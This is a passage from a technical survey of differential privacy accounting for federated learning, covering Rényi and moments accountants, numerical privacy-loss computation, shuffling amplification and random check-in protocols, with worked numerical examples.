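*Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Adaptable Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Ling, Shiu and colleagues, 2025) develops the mechanism described earlier, in which rounding supplies the Gaussian noise. Every client takes part in every round and makes τ local steps, each on one record drawn at random from its n records, so the same record can be drawn more than once. The paper correctly uses the factor 1 − (1 − 1/n)^τ and the sum over repeated draws, but it presents the resulting condition on ε and δ as both necessary and sufficient.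 The condition is only sufficient because it rests on an upper bound, and the sevenfold gap in the example above shows how far a sufficient condition can be from a necessary one. Like Shiu and Ling's paper, it assumes a trusted server.

Mohammadi, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy Meets Federated Learning under Communication Constraints*, do not trust the server, and their clients add Gaussian noise before sending anything. They give the factor as 1 − (1 − b/n)^E, where E is the number of local steps, b the batch size and n the number of records. This is the chance that a record is drawn at least once in E separate draws of b different records. In their pseudo-code, however, each client draws a single subset of Eb records at the start of the round, which gives a factor of Eb/n. With their experimental settings, the two factors are 0.18 and 0.20. The error is harmless because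 they replace the smaller factor with the larger one before calculating the noise.

All of these calculations treat the draw as truly random. Girgis and colleagues note in a footnote that participation in practice also depends on availability, energy use and the time of day, which they do not model.

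## The sampled Gaussian mechanism and its accounting, 2019 to 2021

The amplification lemma is too loose to yield the reported ε of 1.39 because it reduces each round to a single (ε, δ) pair before advanced composition combines the rounds.

The privacy loss of a single sampled round shows how much that summary leaves out. Take units in which the clipping norm is 1, so that the standard deviation σ of the noise equals the noise multiplier. Let y be the component of the noisy sum along Ana's update, measured from the sum of the other clients' updates. An observer who knows those other updates but not whether Ana's phone took part faces a loss of

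L(y) = ln(1 − q + q · e^((2y − 1)/(2σ²))).

With q = 0.001 and σ = 1, the privacy loss is −0.0004 at y = 0, 0.0035 at y = 2 and 0.22 at y = 6. Its standard deviation is about 0.0013. The lemma gives an ε of 0.24 for the round, which the loss exceeds less than once in a billion rounds. Advanced composition then allows for a loss of that size in every round.

### The moments accountant

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016) solved this problem in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, three years before the analysis that most privacy accountants now use. They trained image classifiers on a central server and protected individual images. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, has the same structure as DP-FedAvg, with records in place of clients, so the same privacy analysis applies to both.

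Abadi and colleagues' moments accountant was the forerunner of Rényi differential privacy (RDP), which appeared a year later. For many values of λ, it adds up the exponential moments of the privacy loss, ln E[e^(λL)], over the rounds, and it converts the totals to ε and δ only at the end. The moment for λ is λ times the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1. Abadi and colleagues computed the moments of a sampled round by numerical integration and found that values of λ up to 32 were enough for their purposes.

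For the same training run and noise, with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps, while the lemma with advanced composition gave 9.34. After 40,000 steps, the values were 2.55 and 24.22, respectively.

They also proved that noise of

σ ≥ c₂ · q√(T ln(1/δ)) / ε

is enough for T steps, provided that ε is below c₁q²T. Advanced composition needs a further factor of √ln(T/δ). The theorem shows how the noise has to scale but leaves the constants c₁ and c₂ unspecified, so an engineer still has to run the program to get a number. McMahan and colleagues used that program for DP-FedAvg.

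### Reducing a round to one dimension

Mironov, Talwar and Zhang, three of the 2016 authors, made the analysis more rigorous in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019). They first show, in four steps, that a round with a million clients and a million parameters can be analysed by comparing two distributions of a single number.

1. Fix the group of other clients that the server drew. If Ana's phone is not in the population, the noisy sum is a Gaussian centred on that group's total. If it is, the sum has the same distribution with probability 1 − q, and with probability q a Gaussian shifted by her update.
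2. An observer need not know the group, so the real distributions are averages over all possible groups. The Rényi divergence between two such averages is at most the divergence for the worst single group.
3. Shifting and rotating both distributions together does not change their divergence. The analysis can therefore place the centre at zero and Ana's update along the first axis. Every other coordinate then contains the same noise in both cases and drops out.
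4. If her update is shorter than the clipping norm, adding more noise to the full-length case reproduces her case after rescaling. Adding noise is post-processing, so it cannot increase the divergence.

The remaining step is to compare N(0, σ²) with the mixture (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²). The first step needs Poisson sampling, because the server must draw the other clients the same way whether or not Ana's phone is in the population.

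### Why one direction is enough

Differential privacy has to hold in both directions, so there are two divergences to bound. Write p₀ and p₁ for the densities of N(0, σ²) and N(1, σ²), and m for the mixture. The two quantities are

A = the average of (m/p₀)^α under p₀, and B = the average of (p₀/m)^α under m.

Rényi accounting for the sampled Gaussian mechanism compares the output distribution without a given client, μ₀ = N(0, σ²), with the distribution when that client is sampled with probability q, which is the mixture μ = (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²). The privacy guarantee must hold in both directions, so there are two moments to bound, A = E_{z∼μ₀}[(μ(z)/μ₀(z))^α] and B = E_{z∼μ}[(μ₀(z)/μ(z))^α]. A is easy to expand, but B is harder because the mixture is in the denominator. Mironov and colleagues proved that A is at least as large as B for every order α ≥ 1 and every q, so an accountant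 needs to compute only A.

The proof uses a mirror symmetry. Reflecting the number line about ½ swaps p₀ and p₁, so A and B do not change if each is averaged with its own mirror image. After this averaging, the inequality holds at every single point. At a given point, let u be the larger of the two densities and v the smaller, and define

s = (1 − q) + q·u/v and t = (1 − q) + q·v/u.

The claim at that point rearranges to h(s) ≥ h(1/t), where h(x) = (x^α − x^(1−α))/(x − 1). The function h increases for x ≥ 1. Multiplying out gives st = 1 + q(1 − q)(u/v + v/u − 2), which is at least 1, so s ≥ 1/t and the claim follows. The argument works for any noise that is symmetric around its centre, including Laplace noise.

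### The sum for whole-number orders

Since m/p₀ equals (1 − q) + q·p₁/p₀, raising it to a whole-number power α gives a binomial sum. The average of (p₁/p₀)^k under p₀ is e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), and therefore

A = Σ (α choose k) · (1 − q)^(α−k) · q^k · e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)), for k from 0 to α.

The Rényi divergence of the round is ln(A)/(α − 1). For non-integer α, Mironov and colleagues derive two infinite series that a program can sum until they converge.

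At order 2, the sum reduces to 1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1). In the running example, the divergence is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 1 when the client is known to have joined the round. The divergence falls with the square of the sampling rate q, whereas the lemma reduces a small ε only in proportion to q.

The table shows the calculation for the running example over 10,000 rounds, using the standard conversion, which adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) = 15.2/(α − 1).

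| Order α | Divergence per round | Over 10,000 rounds | Conversion term | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 15.20 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04 | 3.80 | 3.84 |
| 13 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| 14 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.76 | 1.17 | 3.92 |

Order 13 gives an ε of 1.39, as McMahan and colleagues reported. After a million rounds, the best order is 5 and ε is 8.13, which also matches their table.

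Between orders 13 and 14, the divergence increases by a factor of more than 20 because of the last term of the sum, q^α · e^(α(α−1)/(2σ²)). This term is negligible at low orders but grows rapidly once α gets near 2σ² ln(1/q), which is 13.8 here. It comes from extremely rare outputs that reveal Ana's participation almost with certainty. These outputs hardly affect δ, but high Rényi orders weight them very heavily.

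As a result, the accountant cannot use the high orders at which the conversion term would be small. McMahan and colleagues list an ε of 1.17 after a single round, and almost all of that is the conversion term at order 14. For one round, the amplification lemma alone gives a much smaller ε. Gaussian noise with σ = 1 has an ε of 3.55 at δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and sampling at q = 0.001 reduces this to ε = 0.033 at the δ of the running example. The Rényi method adds a large fixed amount to ε at the start and very little for each further round.

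### The closed form and its cap

Mironov and colleagues also give a formula that needs no program: the sampled Gaussian mechanism satisfies RDP of order α with a divergence of at most

2q²α/σ².

The formula holds only if q ≤ 1/5, σ ≥ 4, and α satisfies two further conditions. With K = ln(1 + 1/(q(α − 1))), these are

α ≤ ½σ²K − 2 ln σ, and

α ≤ (½σ²K² − ln 5 − 2 ln σ) / (K + ln(qα) + 1/(2σ²)).

These conditions limit the contribution of the rare outputs that cause the jump described above. The proof splits the integral for A at y = ½ + σ²K. Below that point, the integral is at most 1 + q²α(α − 1)(e^(1/σ²) − 1) for any parameters. Above it, the conditions keep the remainder below 0.9q²α(α − 1)/σ². For σ ≥ 4, the two parts add up to at most 1 + 2q²α(α − 1)/σ². Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the formula.

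Suppose q = 0.001, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with 10,000 rounds. The total divergence is 0.00125α, and the conversion term is 13.8/(α − 1). Without the conditions, the best order would be about 106, giving ε = 0.26. But the first condition limits α to about 26.7. At that order the divergence contributes 0.03 and the conversion 0.54, so the formula gives the weaker guarantee ε = 0.57.

Ignoring the cap gives 0.26, which happens to be true here but does not follow from the theorem. In other settings it gives a false guarantee. For a single round of the running example, which also violates σ ≥ 4, the formula without its conditions gives ε = 0.011, a third of the true 0.033.

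The closed form is also loose within its range. For small q and large σ, the divergence is close to q²α/(2σ²), a quarter of the formula's bound. Computing the binomial sum for the example with σ = 4 gives ε ≈ 0.13 at an order slightly above 200. The formula is useful in proofs and for rough planning, but engineers who can compute the sum have little reason to calibrate noise with it.

### Other noise and other sampling schemes

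*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* proves a version of the binomial sum for any mechanism, including those with non-Gaussian noise, under Poisson sampling and the add-or-remove relation, at whole-number orders. If the mechanism has Rényi divergence ρ(k) at order k without sampling, the factor e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)) becomes e^((k−1)ρ(k)). An accountant can therefore handle sampled Skellam noise, for instance, by using the divergence bound described earlier.

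Zhu and Wang proved a general bound for Poisson sampling in 2019. According to *S-BDT* (2023), a paper on private decision trees, this bound matches the tight one up to a factor close to 1 as long as qα·e^ρ(α) is much smaller than 1. In the running example, that quantity is 0.06 at order 5, used for the million-round calculation, but almost 9 at order 13, used for 10,000 rounds. The condition therefore holds only for the million-round calculation.

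*Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant* (Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan, 2019) gave the first bound for fixed-size samples that covers every mechanism with a known Rényi divergence. The bound assumes sampling without replacement and treats two datasets as adjacent if they differ by replacing one record. Over many rounds of Gaussian noise, it improved the privacy parameters by an order of magnitude compared with combining the subsampling lemma and advanced composition.

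The bound of Wang and colleagues is still conservative. For small q and large σ, with σ measured against the clipping norm, it is about 8q²α/σ² per round. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, compares it with a 2024 bound by Birrell and colleagues of about 2q²α/σ², which is four times the q²α/(2σ²) for Poisson sampling. This last factor of four reflects a difference in what the guarantees cover, since replacing a record can change the sum by twice the clipping norm and the divergence grows with the square of the change.

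### The central-limit approximation

A run of 10,000 rounds adds up 10,000 small and nearly independent losses, so their total is close to a normal distribution. Dong, Roth and Su used this to approximate a whole sampled run by a single Gaussian release, and Bu and colleagues built an accountant on it. The variance of the loss in one round is about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), and the variances add, which gives a Gaussian differential privacy parameter of

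μ = q · √(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For the running example, μ = 0.001 × 100 × 1.31 = 0.131, and the exact conversion for Gaussian noise gives ε = 0.57.

The formula is simple and often accurate, but it is not an upper bound. It becomes exact only in the limit where the number of rounds T grows and q shrinks so that q²T stays fixed. At any finite number of rounds, the real distribution has a heavier upper tail than the normal one, because a client's participation occasionally produces a large loss, and the guarantee depends on that tail. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) plots the approximation for q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷ and shows that it can give an ε significantly below the true value, while the RDP accountant gives one well above it.

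### Computing the whole distribution

The remaining option is to compute the distribution of the total loss directly. If the density of the total loss when Ana's phone is in the population is known, then

δ(ε) = the average of 1 − e^(ε−L) over the outcomes with L above ε,

and there is nothing left to lose in a conversion. The difficulty is computing the distribution of a sum of thousands of losses. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, put the loss of one round on an evenly spaced grid and used the fast Fourier transform. The transform turns the repeated convolution into multiplication, so a program transforms the grid once, raises every entry to the power T and transforms back.

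Their method approximates ε and comes with estimates of its error. A proven bound has to account for two errors, one from moving each loss to a grid point and one from cutting off the tails. In a follow-up, *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism*, Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues (2020) run the calculation twice. One run takes the highest density in each grid cell and places it at the cell's upper end, and the other takes the lowest density and places it at the lower end. Adding a bound on the cut-off error to the first result and subtracting it from the second gives strict upper and lower bounds on δ. The method also covers integer-valued noise. For binomial noise, it allowed up to 75% less variance than earlier bounds at the same privacy level.

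Always rounding up on a grid with a spacing of 4 × 10⁻⁵ could add as much as 0.4 to the total loss after 10,000 rounds, which is a large part of the answer in the running example. Gopi and colleagues round to the nearest grid point and then shift the whole grid to preserve the average loss exactly. The rounding errors then have mean zero and mostly cancel across rounds. For the same grid and number of rounds, their error bound is 0.014, with a δ allowance of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

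Because the errors cancel, the grid can be much coarser. The running time grows as the square root of the number of rounds, compared with at least the 1.5 power for the previous best method. In their tests, the earlier program became unstable beyond 2,000 steps. Their program does not accept values of δ below 10⁻¹⁰, where the limited precision of computer arithmetic starts to matter.

The output is an estimate with lower and upper bounds, and only the upper bound is a guarantee. Publishing the estimate itself therefore provides no guarantee, although the error is usually small enough for this to be harmless.

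### The running example under each method

The table applies the methods to the running example, with q = 0.001, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. In the first row, each client joins exactly 10 out of 10,000 rounds, or 1,000 out of a million, on a published schedule.

| Method | ε after 10,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds | Guaranteed upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published schedule, no sampling | 20.3 | about 660 | yes |
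| RDP, standard conversion | 1.39 | 8.13 | yes |
| RDP, sharper conversion | 1.09 | 7.5 | yes |
| Numerical privacy-loss distribution | about 0.60 | about 7.1 | yes, if the program reports its upper end |
| Central-limit approximation | 0.57 | 7.0 | no |

The second row contains the published values of McMahan and colleagues. The sharper conversion in the third row, which Bok also uses, replaces ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) by

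ln(1 − 1/α) + ln(1/(δα))/(α − 1).

Secret random sampling reduces the guaranteed ε for the same noise from 20.3 to 0.60. To reach 0.60 with a published schedule, the server would need a noise multiplier of about 23 instead of 1. Better accounting brings a smaller improvement, though the true ε for the 2017 example is still less than half of what its authors could prove at the time. After a million rounds the accounting methods nearly agree, because the total loss is then closer to a normal distribution and the best Rényi order is low enough to avoid the jump.

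The table by McMahan and colleagues also shows how strongly ε depends on the sampling rate q. With 10,000 expected clients per round from the same population of a million (q = 0.01), ε is 8.49 instead of 1.39 after 10,000 rounds, and 187 instead of 8.13 after a million. With a population of a billion and 1,000 clients per round, ε is only 0.88 after a million rounds. Raising the noise multiplier from 1 to 3 in the original setting gives an ε of 0.49 after 10,000 rounds and 1.95 after a million. A service can reduce the noise in its average by taking more clients per round, but this raises q, and therefore ε, unless its population grows too.

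### Accountants in 2025 and 2026

Numerical accountants compute the true privacy guarantee for Poisson sampling under the add-or-remove relation as accurately as an engineer wants, so they left little to improve in that setting. Later work has concentrated on other sampling schemes and other kinds of noise.

Fixed-size samples under the replacement relation are harder to account for, because no single pair of Gaussian mixtures is the worst case for every ε. A numerical accountant needs one pair of distributions that covers all values of ε, so it combines two worst cases into an artificial pair. This pair is exact for one round but too pessimistic when composed over many. Bok observes that an RDP accountant needs a worst case for only one order α at a time and can therefore use a less pessimistic pair. This pair consists of two mixtures in the plane whose centres form an isosceles triangle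 with the origin, and finding the worst triangle takes a search over a single number between 0 and ½.

In Bok's comparisons, the new RDP bound always beat the earlier RDP bounds, and after enough rounds it also beat the numerical accountants. For short runs, the numerical accountants were sometimes better. A method with no conversion loss therefore does not always give the better guarantee, contrary to the usual view. Both methods give valid upper bounds, so an engineer can compute both and report the smaller. Bok also points to an optimal conversion from RDP, published in 2026 by Riess and colleagues, which could improve the bound further.

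The accountant in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) works even for noise whose privacy loss distribution has no known formula. It draws random samples of the privacy loss and composes their empirical distribution, following the method of Gopi and colleagues. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, because the samples could be unrepresentative.

*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) applies Fourier accounting to random allocation, in which each participant joins a fixed number of rounds chosen at random.

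Normal approximations are still used for quick checks. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026), on generating synthetic data from private records, uses an Edgeworth expansion, a central-limit approximation corrected for skewness, only to estimate its privacy values. It certifies them with a numerical accountant that rounds every error towards a higher privacy loss.

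## Shuffling and random check-ins: amplification without a sampling server

The accounting in the previous section needs a server that draws a new group of clients for every round and keeps the draw secret. This is hard with phones, which connect when they happen to be charging and online, and the server may not even know how many there are. Instead of relying on the server's draw, an intermediary can hide which client sent which message, or the clients can decide at random when to take part. Either way, the clients add noise before sending anything, so each message already has a local guarantee, written ε₀. The theorems show how much stronger the guarantee is against an observer who cannot tell which message, or which round, was a particular client's.

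### Hiding who sent which message

Suppose 10,000 phones take part in a round. With shuffling, the round goes as follows:

1. Each phone computes its update, clips it, and adds enough noise for a local guarantee of ε₀ = 1.
2. It encrypts the result so that only the server can read it, and sends it to an intermediary, the shuffler.
3. The shuffler removes network addresses and other identifying details, puts the messages in random order and forwards them.
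4. The server decrypts 10,000 noisy messages without knowing which one came from Ana's phone.

If the shuffler and the server collude, Ana is left with the local guarantee of ε₀ = 1.

A yes-or-no survey shows why the shuffled guarantee improves with the number of clients n. If each client reports its true answer with probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 73% and the opposite answer otherwise, then ε₀ is 1. After shuffling, the server learns only the number of yeses. Changing one client's answer shifts that number by at most 1, while the randomness in 10,000 clients' reports gives it a standard deviation of about 44. The standard deviation grows as √n, so one client's relative influence falls as 1/√n.

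Erlingsson, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *Amplification by Shuffling*, proved that this holds for any local randomizer (the procedure by which a client adds noise to its message) whose guarantee has δ₀ = 0. For ε₀ below ½, at least 1,000 clients and δ below 1/100, the shuffled messages satisfy

ε ≤ 12ε₀ · √(ln(1/δ)/n).

The proof builds on the amplification lemma for sampling:

1. A random order is the same as a random order of everyone else followed by a swap that moves Ana to a random position.
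2. An observer reads the messages one by one. At first, each position is Ana's with probability 1/n. The messages read so far can raise the probability for the next position to at most e^(2ε₀)/n, because moving Ana changes the inputs at only two positions.
3. Each message is therefore a mixture that contains Ana's data with a tiny probability, and by the lemma it has a privacy loss of at most 2e^(2ε₀)(e^ε₀ − 1)/n.
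4. Advanced composition over n such messages multiplies this by about √(2n ln(1/δ)), which leaves a factor of 1/√n.

The proof permutes the clients' data before they add noise, whereas a real shuffler permutes messages that already contain noise. The two are equivalent only if all clients use the same randomizer. Clients in one federated round start from the same model, so they can meet this condition. If 2,000 of the 10,000 phones run software that adds a recognisably different amount of noise, shuffling hides each of them only among those 2,000, so n is 2,000 for them.

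### Tighter bounds for weaker local noise

The bound weakens quickly as ε₀ grows, scaling roughly as e^(3ε₀)/√n, but keeping ε₀ small requires so much local noise that training suffers. With 10,000 clients and δ = 10⁻⁶, the theorem gives a shuffled ε of 1.40 for a local ε₀ of 1, which is worse than the guarantee of 1 that holds without shuffling.

*Privacy Amplification via Random Check-Ins* (Balle, Kairouz and colleagues, 2020) tightened step 2 of the proof and reduced the growth to e^(2.5ε₀)/√n. *Hiding Among the Clones* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2020) used a different argument to reach e^(ε₀/2)/√n, which is the best possible rate.

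The proof relies on other clients sometimes behaving exactly like Ana. Let x be Ana's data and x′ the data that replaces it in the adjacent dataset. Under a local guarantee of ε₀, any other phone sends each possible message with at least e^(−ε₀) times the probability that Ana's phone would. We can therefore treat that phone as acting as if it held x with probability e^(−ε₀)/2, as if it held x′ with the same probability, and doing something else otherwise. Phones that act as if they held x or x′ are called clones. Among 10,000 phones with ε₀ = 1, about 3,700 are clones, and the split between x and x′ varies randomly by about 30. Ana's phone adds one to one side or the other. In general there are about n·e^(−ε₀) clones, and the variation in the split grows as the square root of that number, so Ana's message is on the order of e^(ε₀/2)/√n relative to the variation.

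A further gain comes from the similarity between the messages for x and x′ themselves. The final bound is

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8√(e^ε₀ ln(4/δ)/n) + 8e^ε₀/n)),

provided that ε₀ ≤ ln(n/(16 ln(2/δ))), which is 3.76 in the example. The table gives the shuffled ε for 10,000 clients and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Bound | Growth for large ε₀ | ε₀ = 0.5 | ε₀ = 1 | ε₀ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlingsson and colleagues | e^(3ε₀)/√n | 0.19 | 1.40 | above 3 |
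| Balle and colleagues | e^(2.5ε₀)/√n | 0.07 | 0.41 | above 3 |
| Feldman and colleagues | e^(ε₀/2)/√n | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

The newest formula gives a slightly weaker bound at ε₀ = 0.5 because its constants are larger. Feldman and colleagues also provide a program that computes the distributions of the clone counts directly and gives tighter values than their formula.

### Why Gaussian noise needed new proofs

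All three rows assume δ₀ = 0, which Gaussian noise never satisfies. The proofs require that no message be more than e^ε₀ times as likely for one input as for another. With Gaussian noise, a message far out in the tail can identify Ana's data with near certainty, so shuffling no longer hides her if one appears.

The first version of the check-in paper, from July 2020, incorrectly dealt with this by adding the clients' δ₀ values to the total δ and leaving ε unchanged. The version published at NeurIPS that year first replaces the randomizer with a similar one that has δ₀ = 0, which multiplies ε₀ by eight. Because ε₀ appears in an exponent, the resulting bound is useless for most practical noise levels.

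Feldman, who had helped to find the mistake, then proved with McMillan and Talwar that the factor of eight is unnecessary. For Gaussian noise on clipped updates, there is a randomizer with δ₀ = 0 and the same ε₀ whose output differs from the Gaussian one with probability at most δ₀. Across n clients, the two procedures differ with probability at most nδ₀. The shuffling bound on ε therefore stays the same, and δ rises by

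(e^ε + 1)(1 + e^(−ε₀)/2) · nδ₀.

In the example with 10,000 clients and ε₀ = 1, reaching ε = 0.22 with a total δ of 10⁻⁶ requires δ₀ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹. Each client then needs a noise multiplier of about 6.1, compared with 3.7 at δ₀ = 10⁻⁵.

Even this bound is far from tight, because it has to cover the worst randomizer with the same ε₀ and δ₀. Takagi and Liew (2026) write in *Analysis of Shuffling Beyond Pure Local Differential Privacy* that nobody had precisely characterised shuffled Gaussian noise before. Instead of ε₀, they describe each randomizer by one number, the shuffle index χ, which measures how hard it is to tell two inputs apart among other clients' messages. When the number of clients n is large, their formula for δ matches that of a single Gaussian release with μ = 1/(χ√n).

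Suppose each client sends one number between 0 and 1 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 6.1, which again gives ε₀ = 1. Under Takagi and Liew's definitions, χ is between 5.7 and 6.1, so ε is about 0.005 for 10,000 clients, about 40 times smaller than 0.22. The formula is exact only in the limit of many clients, and for finite numbers they provide a program with a controlled error.

The privacy blanket upper bound uses the part of the message distribution that all possible inputs have in common, called the blanket. *Decomposition-Based Optimal Bounds for Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2025) connects this approach with the clone argument. The blanket is large for a single number, but for a clipped update with a million coordinates and the same noise multiplier, its total probability is below 10⁻³⁰, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a whole model update.

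If the server sees only the sum of the updates, the privacy analysis needs no shuffling theorem. The clients' Gaussian noise adds up, and the formula for a single Gaussian release gives the same ε of about 0.005. Shuffling bounds are useful when the server sees the individual messages, or when the sum of the clients' noise has no simple distribution.

### Random check-ins into a fixed window

Random check-ins need no shuffler. Balle, Kairouz and colleagues designed them for a server that cannot choose its clients, and their basic protocol divides training into m time slots:

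1. Each client decides with probability p₀ to take part. If it does, it picks one of the m slots uniformly at random and contacts the server in that slot.
2. The server picks one client at random from those that checked in, sends it the current model, and turns the others away.
3. The chosen client computes a gradient or a federated-averaging update, applies its local randomizer and sends the result.
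4. If no client checked in, the server applies the same randomizer to a vector of zeros. This dummy update contains only noise, so an observer cannot tell that the slot was empty.
5. The server changes the model after every b slots, using the average of the b noisy updates.

Each client contributes at most once in the whole run. For a local randomizer with δ₀ = 0, all the models together satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy under replacement of one client's data, with

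ε = p₀(e^ε₀ − 1) · √(2e^ε₀ ln(1/δ)/m) + p₀²e^ε₀(e^ε₀ − 1)²/(2m).

The two exponential factors have different origins. An observer who has seen the first i − 1 updates can assign slot i a probability of at most

q_i = e^ε₀ / (m·e^ε₀ − (e^ε₀ − 1)(i − 1))

of being the one Ana's phone picked. This rises from 1/m in the first slot to almost e^ε₀/m in the last. Weak local noise makes it easier to rule out the earlier slots, which concentrates suspicion on the remaining ones. By the amplification lemma, the loss in slot i is at most p₀q_i(e^ε₀ − 1). The squares of the q_i add up to about e^ε₀/m, and advanced composition takes the square root of that sum.

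With m = 10,000, p₀ = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a local guarantee of ε₀ = 1 gives a total ε of about 0.0015. Most of this reduction comes from clients not participating, since p₀ = 1 would give 0.15. At ε₀ = 5, the total is 0.96, about 650 times higher than at ε₀ = 1. It reaches 4.6 at ε₀ = 6 and 26 at ε₀ = 7, where the theorem's bound is weaker than the local guarantee alone.

A low p₀ also leaves slots empty. With a million clients and the values above, 10,000 clients check in on average, one per slot. By chance, about 3,700 slots receive no clients and are filled with dummy updates, while the server turns away about as many clients from crowded slots. With five million clients, only about 70 slots stay empty, but the server turns away about 40,000 of the 50,000 clients that check in. The privacy bound does not depend on the population size, so the server can compute ε without knowing how many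 clients there are.

For Gaussian noise, the published theorem again replaces ε₀ with 8ε₀. At ε₀ = 1, this gives an ε of about 218 instead of 0.0015, and the theorem improves on the local guarantee only when ε₀ is below about 0.58. The lemma of Feldman and colleagues appears to fix this, because the server applies the randomizer only m times. Using the lemma to replace the Gaussian randomizer in each slot would leave ε at 0.0015 and raise δ by about 2mδ₀, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ for δ₀ = 10⁻¹¹.

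### Averaged updates and sliding windows

In a variant of the protocol, the server uses the updates of all clients that check in, divides by their number, and skips empty slots. It needs no dummy updates and turns no one away, but the observer can now see which slots were empty, and the division uses a count without noise. For p₀ = 1 and δ₀ = 0, the guarantee is (ε, δ + δ₂) with

ε = e^(2ε₀)(e^ε₀ − 1)ε₁√(2 ln(1/δ)) + e^(4ε₀)(e^ε₀ − 1)²ε₁²/2,

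where ε₁ = √(1/n + 1/m) + √(ln(1/δ₂)/n).

With a million clients, 10,000 slots, ε₀ = 1 and both δ terms equal to 10⁻⁶, ε is 0.93, barely better than the local guarantee. About 100 clients share each slot, but adding more helps only a little, because with that many slots ε stays above about 0.68 however many clients there are. The guarantee also requires that clients do not collude. Balle and colleagues compared the two protocols at the same final ε for convex losses. The noise term in the squared error bound is proportional to 1/(nm) for averaging and to 1/n² for single updates, so it is 100 times larger for averaging in this example. Averaging does better when the loss is smooth and data, not noise, limits accuracy.

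The other variant drops the assumption that clients are available throughout training. There are n time steps, and client j wakes up at step j, stays available for m steps and checks in at a random one of them. The server starts updating the model at step m. The bound is the fixed-window formula with p₀ = 1, so ε is 0.15 for ε₀ = 1 and m = 10,000. For ε₀ = 5 it is about 256, which is useless. A longer window gives more privacy, but more clients check in before training starts or after it ends. Up to 37% of the updates can be dummies. Balle and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that clients wake up in a fixed order, one per step.

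### What check-ins assume

All three protocols assume an honest server, clients that follow the instructions, and communication that no outsider can observe. As with sampling by a server, the amplification is lost against an observer who learns when Ana's phone took part. In the fixed-window protocol, the update in each slot comes from a single client, so only the local noise then protects her.

One reviewer of the check-in paper raised this point in the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2020). Balle and colleagues replied that other amplification results also need a trusted server and private channels. The reviewer accepted this but noted that those results do not rely on updates from so few participants.

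The same reviewer asked what happens when a selected phone drops out before it responds. Balle and colleagues agreed that this would reduce accuracy. They reported no experiments, and their accuracy guarantees hold only for convex losses, so they do not show how well a neural network trains this way. "Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling", which introduces DP-FTRL, a method that needs no random participation, objects that random check-ins also require clients to keep track of the training rounds.

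### Combining shuffling with client and record sampling

Shuffling and sampling can be combined to strengthen a guarantee. In the scheme of Girgis and colleagues, clients and records are drawn at random as described earlier, and the messages then pass through a shuffler. In the earlier example, 1,000 clients send one message each per round, and a given record is used with probability 1 in 100,000. If ε₀ is 1, shuffling the 1,000 messages gives ε ≈ 0.57 at δ = 10⁻⁶, by the formula of Feldman and colleagues, and the amplification lemma reduces ε to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ for that record. For everything on Ana's phone, the relevant probability is 1 in 1,000, so ε is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴.

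With N records and sampling rate q, a round contains qN messages. Shuffling contributes a factor of 1/√(qN) and sampling a factor of q, so the round's ε is proportional to √(q/N). Quadrupling the number of messages per round doubles ε, whereas ε would quadruple under the amplification lemma alone.

This still requires a server that selects clients. In the protocol that Liew, Hasegawa and Takahashi (2022) propose in *Privacy Amplification via Shuffled Check-Ins*, the server broadcasts an invitation in every round, each client independently chooses to respond with probability γ, and the responses go through a shuffler. Unlike in the check-in protocols above, a client can take part in many rounds, and the server can be untrusted as long as the shuffler is honest.

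The analysis resembles that of ordinary Poisson sampling, but the server now receives a list of messages and can count them. Liew and colleagues report that an earlier analysis of Poisson sampling with shuffling was flawed for this reason. It assumed that the shuffling guarantee did not depend on how many clients responded, although each client is better hidden among 1,100 messages than among 900. It also overlooked that shuffling requires the replacement relation. If Ana's message is added to a fixed group, the list grows from 1,000 entries to 1,001, and the server can distinguish the two outcomes perfectly no matter how much noise is added.

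They solve this by separating the cases. Given that k clients responded, every group of k is equally likely, so the round is a fixed-size sample without replacement followed by shuffling k messages. The Rényi divergence of order λ is then at most

(1/(λ − 1)) · ln Σ Pr[k clients respond] · M_k,

where M_k is the exponential moment for a sampled and shuffled group of size k, and the sum runs over all k. The simpler alternative is to choose a number of responses that the round will almost certainly not exceed, and to add the small remaining probability to δ. In experiments on handwritten digits, the sum gave a lower ε than that approach at the same accuracy. The method works for Gaussian noise if the program starts from a bound for δ₀ above 0, such as the one by Feldman and colleagues, and it inherits the looseness of that bound.

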